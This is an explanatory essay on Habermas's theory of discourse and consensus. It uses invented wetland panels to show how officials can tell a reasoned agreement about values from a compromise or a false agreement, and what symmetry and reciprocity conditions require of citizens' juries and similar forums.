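# Telling a reasoned consensus from a compromise or a false agreement, and using the test when groups are asked for their values

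## What does a group's agreement about values tell us?

Public bodies and researchers who want to know what people value sometimes bring a group together to discuss the question before answering it. These are called deliberative methods. In a citizens' jury, a small panel of residents hears witnesses, usually over several days, and then makes a recommendation. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people fills in a questionnaire, discusses the subject and questions experts, and then fills in the questionnaire again. In a valuation workshop, participants discuss something without a market price, such as a view or a marsh, and then state what it is worth, sometimes in money.

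When a discussion seems to end in agreement, the group may have reached a reasoned consensus, a compromise or a false agreement. In a reasoned consensus, everyone accepts a claim because the same reasons convinced them. In a compromise, people settle differing interests, each perhaps for their own reasons. A false agreement only looks like agreement, and can result from pressure, deception, silence, fatigue or vague wording. Readers may be unable to tell from the written record which of these the group reached.

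### Three panels and one sentence

Suppose a river authority has to decide whether to drain a wetland at the edge of a town. It convenes three panels of twelve residents each, and every panel unanimously endorses the sentence "the wetland should be kept".

In panel A, several members arrived wanting the land drained. They looked at flood records, heard that the marsh takes up winter water that would otherwise run into the lower streets, and concluded that the town should not move that risk onto the people who live there. The other members hold the view for the same reasons. In panel B, the farmers would still rather drain the land, but they voted yes in return for yearly compensation. In panel C, two tenants live in cottages that the marsh keeps damp. They would have spoken for draining, but their landlord, who wants the wetland kept, was present, so they said nothing and raised their hands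 with everyone else.

The officials now have three identical results. What may they infer?

They may infer from panel A that certain arguments were enough to convince people who started on the other side, and they can check those arguments. They learn from panel B of a payment at which the farmers will stop objecting, which is useful but isn't evidence that the farmers think the wetland is worth keeping. An official who writes "local farmers value the wetland" is mistaken, and if the payments are cancelled on that basis, the farmers will object again. In panel C, the tenants' two votes carry no information about what the tenants think. The other ten votes are also weaker evidence, because those ten people never heard about the damp, and nobody knows whether it would have mattered to them.

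### How long it lasts, and whom it binds

Jürgen Habermas (1929 to 14 March 2026) was a German philosopher and sociologist. He taught at Heidelberg and Frankfurt, among other places, and directed a Max Planck institute in Starnberg, according to Suhrkamp's *On the Passing of Jürgen Habermas* (2026). Much of his work was about how people can settle disputes, including disputes about what is right, by giving one another reasons.

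In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas discussed how well agreements last while arguing with K. H. Ilting, who explained norms as contracts. On Ilting's account, a demand tells the hearer what the speaker wants done, and the hearer complies out of inclination or from fear of something worse. A contract joins two demands, so that each party does what the other wants. Ilting's account leaves no point in asking for further justification, since both sides had a sufficient motive to sign. Panel B fits this account fairly well.

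Habermas objected that if an agreement rests only on inclination, interest and fear, nothing explains why a party should still feel bound once those motives change. If grain prices double, for example, the farmers have as good a motive for draining as they once had for holding off. Ilting answered that anyone who accepts a norm also accepts a more basic one, under which an earlier act of will stays binding despite a later one. Habermas then asked what motive anyone could have for accepting that more basic norm.

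It is a good reply, but it settles less about panel B than it might seem to. The farmers may well be bound by their word. If so, their obligation comes from a norm about keeping bargains and doesn't depend on whether the wetland is worth keeping. They could defend that norm with reasons, but it presumably binds them only while the payments arrive.

Panel A's agreement can lapse as well. If a better survey shows that the marsh holds back hardly any water, the members ought to think again. But they can discuss whether the survey is a ground for changing their judgement, whereas a rise in grain prices is just a change in what some of them want. Habermas's point concerns what gives someone a reason to stand by an agreement, not how long it will last. Frightened tenants can keep quiet for forty years, and people can forget arguments that once convinced them. Grain prices are a better guide for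 officials who want to predict when the farmers will start digging.

As for whom an agreement binds, officials can take panel A's reasons to a thirteenth resident and ask for objections. They can't do the same with panel B's compensation, which gives a farmer who isn't receiving any no reason to agree. But because panel A includes only twelve of the town's residents, its agreement supports at most a supposition that the others affected would agree if they went through the same arguments.

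How far that supposition extends depends on the kind of reasons the group had. Habermas later separated moral questions, about norms that hold for everybody, from ethical questions, about the identity and good life of a particular person or community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, answers to ethical questions have only relative validity, meaning that they hold for the community concerned. "This has always been a marsh town" might convince all twelve members but give a visitor from elsewhere no reason to agree. "Draining would push the flood onto people who gain nothing from it" is a reason the visitor can weigh too. Much of what people say about landscapes is probably like the first reason, so even a perfectly reasoned consensus about a wetland may have limited validity outside the community that reached it.

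### What a speaker claims

To tell the panels apart, it helps to look at what a single speaker commits herself to. In the opening essay of *Communication and the Evolution of Society* (1976), Habermas argued that anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding makes certain claims for what she says, and supposes that she could make good on them if someone asked. He called these validity claims. (The word does not have its textbook sense in logic, where it describes inferences that preserve truth.)

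When a member of panel A says, "We shouldn't drain it, because the lower streets would flood," she makes three claims. She claims that draining would cause flooding (truth), that it would be wrong to do that to the people there (rightness), and that she means what she says and isn't, for instance, just protecting the view from her house (sincerity). A listener can contest the first by asking for the flood records, the second by asking why the lower streets matter more than the farmers' living, and the third by asking why she never mentioned her house.

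A "yes" can fall short on any of the same points. The tenants in panel C fall short on sincerity, since they raised their hands for a belief they don't hold. The farmers in panel B are sincere about the deal, but their vote doesn't depend on any claim that keeping the wetland is right. Panel A could fall short on truth if somebody copied the flood records wrongly. Habermas's essay also lists a claim to comprehensibility, which later summaries often leave out. If half a panel takes "kept" to mean "left wild" and the other half takes it to mean "not built on", they have agreed only on the wording. Habermas did not consider full agreement on all these points normal. He wrote that most conversation falls in the gray areas between consensus and either incomprehension or open discord.

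The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* concludes that Habermas's argument for exactly three claims begs the question. It includes Dorschel's objection that a hearer may also reject an utterance because of its volume or style. This is awkward for a theory of meaning, but it matters little to someone reading a panel's minutes. If there is another way for a "yes" to go wrong, the reader can add it to the checklist.

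Another criticism, with more practical importance, is that Habermas tended to conflate understanding a claim with agreeing with it. The German word *Verständigung* covers both, an ambiguity he acknowledged. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a person can understand a claim that something is right without knowing how anyone would justify it, let alone accepting the justification. A landowner can fully understand the flood argument and still vote to drain. So if a facilitator reports that her panel "reached an understanding", the officials still don't know whether its members agreed.

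### What happens when somebody objects

People usually take validity claims on trust. When someone refuses to, and the speakers can't repair their shared understanding, Habermas saw three ways to go on. They can try to get their way by other means, stop talking, or argue about the disputed claim, treating it as a hypothesis.

Habermas called this way of arguing discourse, a much narrower term than the everyday word. Under his 1973 definition, participants discuss only the disputed claims. Nobody restricts who takes part or what they bring up, except as testing the claims requires. Only the better argument has any force, which excludes every motive except a cooperative search for the truth.

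Suppose that on the first morning of panel A a retired builder said he didn't believe the flood story. The others could have outvoted him, but they stopped treating the flooding as known, sent for the river-gauge records and went through them with him. That is discourse about a truth claim. In the afternoon somebody asked why farmers should give up income to keep the lower streets safe. Measurements can't settle that question, so the members had to say what they thought people may fairly ask of one another, and whether they would accept the same burden in the farmers' place.

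Many philosophers would say that the afternoon was a waste of time, or at least that it wasn't really argument. Habermas attributed to Max Weber and Karl Popper the view that reason can check whether a person's values are consistent and whether the resulting goals are achievable, but can't determine which values to choose. If that view is correct, panel A's members were convinced only about the water, and just happened to want the same thing on the rest.

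Habermas replied that this view rests on counting only deductive proof as argument. Following Charles Peirce and Stephen Toulmin, he held that in both science and ethics, explanations and justifications can give people good grounds for accepting a claim that doesn't follow with logical necessity. He didn't deny that people hold many different values, but he thought argument could help separate the interests everyone could share from those that remain particular to some.

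That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that any given dispute about values will end in agreement. A reader who sides with Weber can also keep a reduced version of the distinction between the panels, since changing one's mind because of a flood record is still different from changing one's vote because of a cheque.

### Convincing people and getting them to comply

Habermas calls these communicative action and strategic action. In communicative action, people coordinate because they freely agree that the goal is reasonable. In strategic action, each person pursues their own goal and gets the others to cooperate through influence, incentives or threats. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the desires and fears that make someone cooperate in strategic action are only contingently related to the goal they are helping to achieve. The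 compensation in panel B, for example, has nothing to do with marshes. The same money might have bought votes for draining if it had been offered to the birdwatchers.

Both approaches can often achieve the same goal. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neighbours on a rural road talk it over and agree to take turns clearing the snow. A rich recluse on the same road could instead get it cleared by ringing the mayor and hinting that a campaign donation depends on it.

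Panel A is communicative and panel B is strategic. Panel C is also strategic, but this is harder to see because the landlord made no threat and may have done nothing. He might be mortified to learn why his tenants were so quiet. The tenants themselves calculated that silence would protect their tenancy, so an observer who watches only for bullying will miss it. Unlike in panel B, the strategy in panel C is concealed. Everybody at the farmers' table knew they were bargaining, whereas the tenants' raised hands worked only because the others took them for honest opinions.

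Calling an action "strategic" is not a criticism. Habermas thought that markets and bureaucracies rightly run on strategic action, since modern societies couldn't function if every transaction required people to convince one another. He tended to describe strategic actors as egocentric, but several critics, including Joseph Heath, have answered that people can act strategically without being selfish, which also seems right. A farmer in panel B might want the compensation to pay her brother's medical bills. Her vote is still part of a bargain, because the classification depends on how the authority got her assent, not on her motive.

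Habermas also claimed that communicative action is the basic form and that strategic action depends on it. Most commentators think he failed to show this. But sorting the panels requires only that the two kinds of action differ.

### Judging an agreement by how it came about

If we can't tell the panels apart by the result, we have to look at the discussion. Habermas's central idea is to judge an agreement by how it came about, in particular by whether participants had equal chances to speak and to challenge, to express themselves openly, and to make or refuse demands.

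This is different from checking whether the chair followed the rules, because a procedure deserves trust only if there are reasons to trust it. Panel C's chair may have followed every rule: she sent out the agenda, invited each person to speak and counted the votes correctly. Habermas rejected a similar reliance on rules in his debate with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a state's decision is legitimate if it results from the proper procedure. Habermas answered that correct legal form can be a mask, and gave the example of a fascist regime whose administrative acts are all formally in order.

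An obvious objection to the whole approach is that whether the wetland should be kept depends on floods, birds, farms and cottages, not on who was sitting next to whom. Habermas's discourse ethics, his theory of how people justify norms, leaves room for this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, a consensus reached in the right way is a good test of whether a norm is valid, but it doesn't make the norm valid. So Panel A could be wrong, and Panel C could be right if damp cottages are a small matter compared with flooded streets. When the officials hear about the landlord, they lose their grounds for relying on the twelve votes, but they don't learn that the wetland should be drained. To regain those grounds, they would have to ask the tenants again with the landlord out of the room.

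## What separates a reasoned consensus from a compromise?

The farmers in panel B still want to drain the wetland, but they will leave it alone as long as they are compensated. People settle many disagreements this way, and it would be odd to treat every such deal as a failed consensus. In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas tried to explain what a compromise lacks and when people can justify one anyway, for which he set a demanding standard.

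### From contracts to shared interests

Habermas objected that Ilting's contracts can't explain why people stay bound once their motives change. He then considered a more flexible contract theory, which lets the parties revise a norm when circumstances change. Such a theory has to specify which changes justify a revision. If any change of motive does, a norm binds people no more than a command they happen to be obeying. If only some do, the theory has to distinguish good motives from bad ones, which it can't do because it treats every motive as merely a fact about someone. Habermas concluded that we can single out some motives only by giving reasons for them.

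So Habermas replaced the contracting parties with a community of everyone affected, who test a proposed norm by arguing about it. If they agree, he wrote, the norm expresses a "common interest ascertained without deception". The interest is common because nobody is under pressure, so people accept only what all of them can want. It is free of deception because they also discuss how each of them interprets their own needs. Habermas called interests that people can agree on in such a discussion generalizable.

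Interpreting needs can help people find an interest they share. A farmer who says "I need forty drained acres" is stating an interest nobody else has. If the others ask why, he may say that he needs the farm to carry his family through a bad year, and they may all agree that no household should lose its living so that others can stay dry. They have then found a shared interest, and perhaps a different solution. But a shared interest can be too general to be useful. Everyone wants a good life, for example, but that doesn't help anyone decide what to do with a marsh. The definition alone doesn't settle how general a description may be.

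### When is a compromise justified?

In Habermas's 1973 account, norms that express generalizable interests rest on a rational consensus, or would if people had the chance to discuss them. Other norms rest on force, except for compromises, which adjust particular (non-generalizable) interests that others have no reason to share. He thought people could justify a compromise indirectly if the parties have a balance of power and the interests they are negotiating really are non-generalizable. If either condition fails, the result is a pseudo-compromise (*Scheinkompromiss*).

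Crossing the two conditions gives four cases, shown here with invented examples.

| | The interests are particular | Everyone affected could have shared the interest |
|---|---|---|
| The parties have roughly equal power | Justified compromise. The farmers own the land and are free to refuse. They give up draining it for a yearly payment that covers the lost crops. | Pseudo-compromise. A growers' association and a builders' association, equally strong, agree to drain half the marsh each. Members of both live in the lower streets, but nobody mentions flooding. |
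| One party has much more power | Pseudo-compromise. The farmers rent from the river authority. They accept a quarter of their lost income because it could otherwise end their leases. | Pseudo-compromise. The marsh filters the town's drinking water. The largest employer wants to dig it up for peat and threatens to leave. Residents give in and get a sports hall. |

Few people would defend the two settlements in the bottom row. The deal between the associations is harder to fault, because neither had more power than the other and both got what they wanted. But their members unknowingly gave up a protection that all of them would have wanted if they had discussed it. Habermas's example was the settlement between labour and capital in advanced capitalist countries. He argued that even if the two sides were equally strong, the settlement would remain questionable as long as it excluded any discussion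 of whether their interests really were particular to each side.

It is also unclear how equal the parties have to be. Habermas mentioned institutions meant to secure a balance, such as the separation of powers, and the private law that gives each person a protected area in which to pursue their own interests, but neither provides a way to measure equality. In panel B, the farmers' bargaining position depends largely on what would happen if they refused. They are bargaining from strength if the authority would then have to leave them alone, but the same payment would look like a pseudo-compromise if the authority could buy their land compulsorily for next to nothing. Readers can't tell which it was from minutes that record only the sum.

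A balance of power does not guarantee that people agree freely either. Zanetti's (2011) account of moral compromise in *Justice, Peace and Compromise* excludes coercive conditions, where one side uses its greater power to worsen the other's options until only one is left. A slave who works an extra day to escape further beatings has not compromised. But she accepts two objections. People often settle for second best because they face the prospect of a damaging conflict, and evenly matched parties may threaten each other all the more. She therefore proposes considering the parties' motives too, though she concedes that nobody can establish these empirically. Requiring a balance of power is still worthwhile because it guards against exploitation, but two neighbours with equally good lawyers can frighten each other into a deal.

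### Finding out whether an interest is shared

The second condition implies, as Habermas openly accepted, that only discourse can test whether an interest is generalizable. People therefore can't justify a compromise unless they have first tried to reach a consensus through argument and failed. A river authority that opens its first meeting with a schedule of payments may reach a sensible deal, but it has no grounds for claiming that the farmers' interests were of the kind that called for a compromise.

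For the same reason, Habermas ranked democracy above the separation of powers. He held that balancing one power against another is legitimate only where people can't justify their interests to each other by argument, and that they need democratic discussion to find out where they can't.

Discussions also fail because the hall closes at nine, or because two of the members can't stand each other. A failure is therefore good evidence that an interest is particular only if the discussion was a good one. Habermas's standard for this was the ideal speech situation, the conditions under which only the better argument could decide. Real panels approximate these conditions at best, so any verdict that a compromise is justified has to be provisional, and it falls if someone later finds an argument that both sides accept. That seems tolerable, because officials can at least find out, before they start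 paying, whether anybody has looked for a solution that everyone could support.

Habermas wanted to apply the idea to whole societies as well as single deals. He asked which norms people would have accepted if they had decided through discussion, with adequate knowledge of their society's limits. Where the norms in force differ from these, there may be suppressed generalizable interests, which everyone could have shared but which existing arrangements keep out of discussion. In his view, pseudo-compromises help to legitimate complex modern societies. Ideologies played a larger part in legitimating earlier societies, by presenting arrangements as good for everyone and keeping people from testing whether they were.

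Habermas recognized that a theorist who attributes interests to other people is guessing. A social scientist can act as an advocate and simulate the discussion between the groups involved, but this yields only a hypothesis. Confirming it directly would require the groups to hold the discussion themselves. Failing that, a researcher can check whether conflicts break out where the hypothesis predicts them. Habermas also discussed possible indicators listed by the sociologist Claus Offe, such as gaps between what a constitution promises and what the state delivers, and written rules that exclude people. Offe pointed out that a society is unlikely to write down all its exclusions. A bylaw that lets only landowners speak at wetland hearings is easy to find, but the pressure on panel C's tenants to keep quiet in front of their landlord isn't written in any bylaw.

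According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Riker and other political scientists of the Rochester School consider it an illusion that there are "equal interests of all" for laws to serve. If they are right, nothing belongs in the right-hand column of the table, and we can judge settlements only by the balance of power. Their view seems more plausible for a national budget than for a street of houses that floods, where residents share an interest in stopping the water.

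### The same reasons

Habermas later based the distinction on people's reasons for agreeing. In *The Inclusion of the Other* (1998), he argues that people who negotiate a compromise may accept it for different reasons, whereas people who reach agreement by argument must accept it for the same reasons. He had drawn the same contrast in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). This test is easier to apply because people can state their reasons, while nobody can directly observe whether an interest is generalizable.

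German has separate words for two things that the English word "agreement" covers. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), an extract from *The Inclusion of the Other*, Habermas used *Einverständnis* for an agreement that rests on reasons for thinking the norm is right, and *Vereinbarung* for a contract that makes sense to each party from its own self-centred point of view. The flood argument in panel A is a reason for thinking that the town should keep the wetland, whereas a farmer's cheque is a reason for that farmer to vote yes.

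Whether people agree for the same reason depends on how finely we describe their reasons. One member of panel A might worry about people drowning and another about ruined houses. With a fine enough description, any two people's reasons differ. With one as coarse as "it's better all round", even the farmers in panel B share a reason with the rest of their panel. A workable reading is that each member must recognise the others' reasons as good grounds for the conclusion, even if they would weigh them differently. The member who worries about houses can see the danger of drowning as a good ground, but a birdwatcher can't see the farmer's cheque as one.

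None of this makes compromise second-rate. Compromises form "the core of politics", Habermas wrote in *Between Facts and Norms* (1999), a short article that looks back on the 1992 book. He thought that laws get their legitimacy partly from argument and partly from fair bargaining, provided that the legal system organises both appropriately. The article doesn't explain what makes bargaining fair. Judging by the 1973 book, it would require at least a rough balance of power, and it would still matter whether anyone had checked for shared interests first.

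### Different reasons without a bargain

Some agreements fit neither description, because people have different reasons and yet nobody bargains. The best-known example is the American political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. Rawls assumed that citizens of a free society will keep disagreeing about religion and the good life, but he hoped they could still endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Catholic might draw on church teaching, for example, and a utilitarian on the general happiness.

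Habermas saw that an overlapping consensus doesn't fit easily into his own distinction between consensus and compromise. He wrote that it is like a compromise because the parties have different reasons, but unlike one because those reasons are moral.

Habermas objected to how the consensus comes about. On Rawls's account, each citizen first works out a conception of justice that she thinks all reasonable people could accept. She then fits it into her wider beliefs. Finally, she takes into account that other reasonable citizens have done the same, without examining their reasons. Habermas called this mutual observation, in which a consensus happens to people. He also doubted that a consensus would emerge, because people who reason only from inside their own outlooks have no common standpoint from which to judge what is equally good for everyone, or even which outlooks count as reasonable.

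Rawls could reply that citizens must already set their wider doctrines aside in the first step, so they presumably do share some reasons about what free and equal citizens owe each other. Habermas answered that Rawls was unofficially using the standpoint he had left out. The two seem closer on this point than their argument suggests. Both need some reasons that everyone can examine together, but they differ over how much of the justification depends on those reasons.

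In the 1990s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less ambitious kind of agreement, which he called an incompletely theorized agreement. People accept a particular result or a modest rule while they disagree, or keep quiet, about the deeper principle behind it. For example, they may all want to protect endangered species, although some think we owe this to nature, some worry about ecological stability and others hope for new medicines. Sunstein considered such agreements a normal and often sensible way for judges and citizens to live with their disagreements.

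The same could easily happen on a wetland panel. In panel D, an engineer wants to keep the marsh because it holds back floods, a churchgoer because it is part of creation, and a birdwatcher because bitterns nest there. If the members don't accept one another's reasons, and we test only whether their reasons are the same, we have to call this a compromise, which is clearly wrong because nobody gave anything up.

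A second, better test is whether each side would still support the settlement if the other side were gone. Zanetti, drawing on the political theorist Andrew Lister, observes that in a compromise each side supports the settlement only because the other continues to press for something else. If everyone who wanted to keep the marsh moved away from panel B's town, the farmers would start digging. If the birdwatcher left panel D's town, the engineer and the churchgoer would still want to keep the marsh.

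For officials, panel D's agreement is in one way more secure than panel A's. A new survey could refute the flood argument and end panel A's whole consensus, whereas panel D would lose only its engineer. But panel A's agreement gives officials much more guidance for the next decision, because its members know what they were trying to protect. If the authority proposes a boardwalk through the reeds, or a cheaper pumping station that would do the same job as the marsh, panel D's three members may immediately disagree.

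### Going along without being convinced

The 1973 scheme fits conflicts of principle badly, since someone who defends a principle isn't claiming a particular interest. Zanetti uses the term "moral compromise" for cases in which people accept, for moral reasons, an option they still consider second best. She contrasts this with a city that splits its money between a small opera house and a football stadium, which is only a problem of distribution.

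Her main example is German law, which treats abortion in the first three months of pregnancy as illegal but exempts it from punishment. A liberal who considers abortion a private matter has to accept the time limit and compulsory counselling, while a conservative who considers the embryo inviolable has to accept much more. Some critics have called the law inconsistent because it tolerates a widespread practice while declaring it unlawful.

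Zanetti argues that people accept such an arrangement on moral grounds because they want social peace and respect opponents who have also thought hard about the question. They therefore share the conviction that peace matters more, but she rejects the objection that this makes the arrangement a consensus, because they share only this minimal conviction about how to deal with the conflict. They still disagree about embryos, and they regret that they couldn't get what they consider the best solution.

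Regret seems a weak marker. A member of panel A who grew up on one of the farms might find the flood argument completely convincing and still be sorry about the fields. The rest of the reply is stronger, and it sharpens the same-reasons criterion because we have to ask what the shared reasons support. Two people can share a reason for ending a quarrel without sharing a reason for thinking the outcome is right. For example, a panel might vote unanimously because all its members think a divided report would harm the town. They would then have agreed to submit the sentence "the wetland should be kept" without having agreed that it is true.

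A moral compromise also has to meet a minimum standard. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, Zanetti calls a compromise rotten if it shows contempt for the rights of the people involved, or if it disadvantages a group whose justified claims the parties have to ignore. She notes that religious conservatives would call the abortion law rotten because embryos never have a chance to speak. Two parties can be equally powerful and sincere and still reach a settlement that harms people who have no part in the negotiation. Habermas's requirement that everyone affected should have the chance to join the argument protects those people better, at least if they can speak.

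### Which question did the group answer?

Even when the same reasons convince everybody involved, those people may all come from one town. Habermas distinguished pragmatic, ethical and moral questions. Pragmatic questions are about how best to get what people already want, such as whether a marsh or a concrete wall would keep the town's streets dry more cheaply. Ethical questions are about the good life for a person or community, and moral questions are about what is equally in the interest of all.

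Agreement plays a different role in pragmatic questions than in moral ones. A pragmatic answer depends largely on facts, so a unanimous panel can be wrong about whether a wall will hold. According to Habermas, agreement on a factual claim is only evidence that it is true, while agreement among everyone concerned helps to make a moral norm valid. He therefore saw consensus as more than a test of a norm, though he insisted that it must still rest on good reasons.

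His rule for moral argument, the principle of universalization, requires that everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the effects that general adherence to a norm would foreseeably have on each person's interests and values. People's ethical commitments therefore count in answering the moral question. For example, a stranger has reason to count the loss to families who have cut reeds on a marsh for two hundred years if the town drains it, even though their history gives her no reason to love the marsh herself.

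Habermas thought that people in a pluralistic society who try to work out a shared ethical outlook are bound to fail, because reflecting on their values only leads them to competing ideas of the good. He thought they could still argue about moral questions, since they share the practice of arguing. If he was right, anyone who convenes a mixed panel to find out "what the region values" should be surprised by a full consensus, and should check how mixed the panel was. But he may have been too pessimistic about single places and objects, since the members of Panel D all value the marsh without having a common outlook.

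Many philosophers reject the division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Seyla Benhabib, Thomas McCarthy and Hilary Putnam among those who argue that Habermas can't separate ethics from morality, mainly because his idea of a valid moral norm already includes values. Charles Taylor and Martin Seel deny that what is morally right takes priority over what is good. Matthias Kettner objects that Habermas established the three types by "terminological fiat". Rainer Forst is one of the few who defend the distinction. Habermas allowed that people can treat many questions as either ethical or moral.

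A question such as "what is the wetland worth to us?" mixes all three kinds, and panel members don't label their answers, but officials can sort the reasons afterwards. They can put the moral ones to a neighbouring town and expect a serious answer. They can report the ethical ones as things these residents care about and the neighbours ought to take into account. But they have no grounds for assuming that people in another valley, with a similar wetland and a different history, would value theirs the same way.

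## What do the symmetry and reciprocity conditions demand?

Sorting a panel's reasons helps only if its members agreed because of them. Panel C's minutes could contain the same flood argument as panel A's and record that the tenants appeared to agree, and an official who sorted the argument correctly would still be misled. So he also needs to know whether everyone in the room could have said no.

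Habermas listed the conditions in "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"), an essay of the early 1970s. They mattered a great deal because, as Greve (2026) recalls in an obituary, he measured the truth of a statement by whether there was consensus on it in an ideal speech situation. He couldn't define that situation by asking a group whether its own agreement was sound, because that second agreement would need checking too. Nor did he want to fix in advance which arguments are good, since a group may need to dispute that as well. So he described the discussion by the chances it gives each person.

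### Four equal chances

In the ideal speech situation, everyone has an equal chance:

1. to open a discussion and keep it going, by speaking and replying, asking and answering;
2. to make assertions, interpret, explain and justify, and to challenge what others put forward;
3. to express attitudes, feelings and intentions;
4. to command and refuse, permit and forbid, make and accept promises, and give and demand an account of what people have done.

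The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib divided this list in two in *Critique, Norm, and Utopia* (1986). She called the chances to open, continue, assert and challenge the symmetry condition, which concerns only what people may do in the discussion. The chances to express oneself and to command or refuse make up her reciprocity condition, which concerns how people already relate to one another. Habermas's wording supports the division, because he admitted to discourse only speakers who have the chances to express themselves and to refuse "as agents", meaning in their lives outside the discussion.

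These labels have different meanings in other books. Habermas used "symmetry" for a general demand that covers all four chances. Benhabib later wrote about "egalitarian reciprocity", a moral principle closer to what she had earlier called symmetry.

Habermas came to dislike the name "ideal speech situation" too. In a published conversation (Habermas, Demmerling and Krüger), he called it quite misleading because it turns the presuppositions of an argument into a thing. The political theorist Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, argues that he never meant the ideal speech situation to be put into practice. She argues that people misread him when they try to build it in mini-publics, which are small forums, such as citizens' juries, whose members are usually chosen at random. But officials can use the conditions to look for faults in a discussion without expecting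 any village meeting to satisfy them. The American legal scholar Solum (1989), in *Freedom of Communicative Action*, used them in roughly this way to assess court decisions on free speech.

### Getting a question raised and answered

Whoever chooses the question can largely determine the answer. Suppose the river authority asks a panel whether to keep the whole wetland or drain all of it. Twelve people may honestly prefer to keep it, although eight of them would have chosen half a marsh and a better embankment had they been able to propose it. Giving everyone an equal chance to open discussion guards against this. Participants also need an equal chance to continue the discussion, so that they don't agree out of fatigue. If the chair calls the vote when the last doubter has a bus to catch, she probably says yes because she has to leave, not because she has been persuaded.

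Habermas gave these chances to all potential participants, including people the organisers never invited. Solum infers that an agreement isn't rationally motivated if the group reached it only by shutting out someone who would have disagreed.

Organisers of mini-publics try to meet this demand with stratified random selection, drawing names by lot within categories such as age or district. But an equal chance of a seat doesn't guarantee an equal chance to speak. If 60 of a town's 6,000 residents live in damp cottages, a simple lottery for twelve seats will leave all 60 out almost nine times in ten. An organiser who knows about the damp can reserve a seat for one of them, but one who doesn't will have to go door to door around the marsh to find out.

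Equal chances to assert and challenge guard against deference, deception and vague wording. If only the authority's engineer has seen the flood model, the others can believe her or keep quiet, but they can't test what she says. The chance to challenge also lets a member ask what "kept" means before the panel votes on it.

A challenge can also target the assumptions behind a claim or the terms used to state it. Suppose the engineer estimates that draining would cause £40,000 of flood damage a year. One member may dispute the figure. Another may accept it but deny that the cheapest option is the right one. A third, whose family has always cut reeds there, may object to describing the marsh in pounds at all. Habermas wanted people to be free to move between these levels, so that no prior opinion is permanently protected from criticism. A chair who rules the reed-cutter's objection off the subject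 has therefore broken the condition, even if she let him speak for his full three minutes.

Equal chances don't require equal speaking time, since a member with nothing to add can pass. Solum reads the condition strictly, as excluding any discussion in which some participants aren't allowed the same quantity or quality of speech as others. Even on this reading, the condition only limits what people may prevent one another from doing, and whether they use their equal chances equally is a question for research.

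### Being able to speak openly and refuse

A group can exchange arguments freely and still agree for reasons that nobody has mentioned. A landowner may argue for the bitterns while planning to sell holiday lodges with a view of them. His arguments may be good, but the others would probably check his facts more carefully if they knew his plans. The condition that everyone has an equal chance to express attitudes, feelings and intentions covers what people keep back, whether from calculation or from shame. A widow who can't face another damp winter may agree about the floods because that is easier than admitting it.

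The condition also allows people to express their emotions, contrary to the common impression that Habermas wanted emotions kept out of discussion. Solum points out that saying "I feel angry" ordinarily involves neither force nor deception. He thinks hiding an emotion distorts a discussion and honestly disclosing it helps prevent distortion.

Taken strictly, though, the condition requires more than any organiser could arrange, because people must also be honest with themselves. Solum says the ideal speech situation excludes self-deception, whether from neurosis or from ideology. Members can't declare their self-deception to a chair as they would their financial interests, because they aren't aware of it.

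Panel C most obviously lacked the equal chance to command and refuse. The landlord and his tenants had the same right to speak in the hall, and the chair enforced it. Outside the hall, he can raise the rent, put off a repair, forbid a dog and ask why last month's payment was late. They can ask him for things but can't make him answer for anything. When the chair invited the tenants to comment, they had to consider her question and also the fact that he would still own their cottages after the meeting.

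No rule of debate can remove that difficulty. Habermas argued that people can really use formally equal chances to speak only if their obligations to each other are mutual. The landlord could promise not to hold anything against his tenants, but this would reassure them only if they could hold him to it, which is one of the chances they lack.

On a strict reading, the conditions require people to be equals, so a landlord and his tenant, or an employer and her staff, could never reach a reasoned consensus. Hardly any agreements in any existing society would pass. A weaker reading allows inequality as long as nobody can use it, or appear able to use it, to influence the matter under discussion. The weaker reading seems more sensible for a vote about a marsh. The tenants would still be unequal to their landlord, but with secure leases, a law against eviction in reprisal and a secret ballot,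 they would have little to fear from voting to drain the marsh.

Moving a landlord to a different panel from the tenants deals only with the landlord's personal power over them. Hammond distinguishes this kind of power from a more diffuse, structural domination that is often invisible. People who have depended on the same landlord for thirty years may have stopped thinking of damp as something they can complain about, and protecting them on the evening of the vote comes too late to change that.

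Habermas's later political theory approaches the same problem through rights. *Discourse, Democracy (and Socialism?)* (Ryan, 1999) lists the kinds of rights that citizens must grant one another in *Between Facts and Norms*: equal individual freedoms, membership, legal protection, political participation, and living conditions that give people equal opportunities to use the others. The right to such living conditions partly serves the same purpose as the reciprocity condition, because a tenant who could afford to move can disagree with her landlord much more easily than one who couldn't.

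The landlord in panel C took part, but powerful people can also refuse to. Ryan writes that he would happily have an open-ended chat with the newspaper owner Conrad Black about the role of the media in a democracy, but he isn't sure how to persuade Black to take part.

### What would organisers have to arrange?

The conditions translate into six practical requirements. The arrangements below are invented for the wetland panels.

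| Requirement | What it could involve | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Look for everyone affected, including people outside the town boundary. Draw lots within groups, reserve seats for small ones, and pay for lost wages and childcare. | Agreement among the people who were easy to invite |
| Agenda control | Let members add options, reword the sentence and reopen a point. | Agreement to the less bad of two options that the authority chose |
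| Time | Hold no vote while anyone still wants to reply. Meet again after a week. | Agreement from fatigue |
| Information | Send out plain-language papers in advance. Let members choose some of the witnesses, and hire an engineer who doesn't work for the authority. | Agreement from deference, ignorance or deception |
| Protection from reprisal | Use a secret ballot, keep names out of the minutes, and establish beforehand what the law does about retaliation. | Agreement from fear |
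| Independence | Seat nobody with their own landlord, employer or creditor. Check whose lease or grant depends on the authority itself. | Agreement that one person's hold over another produced |

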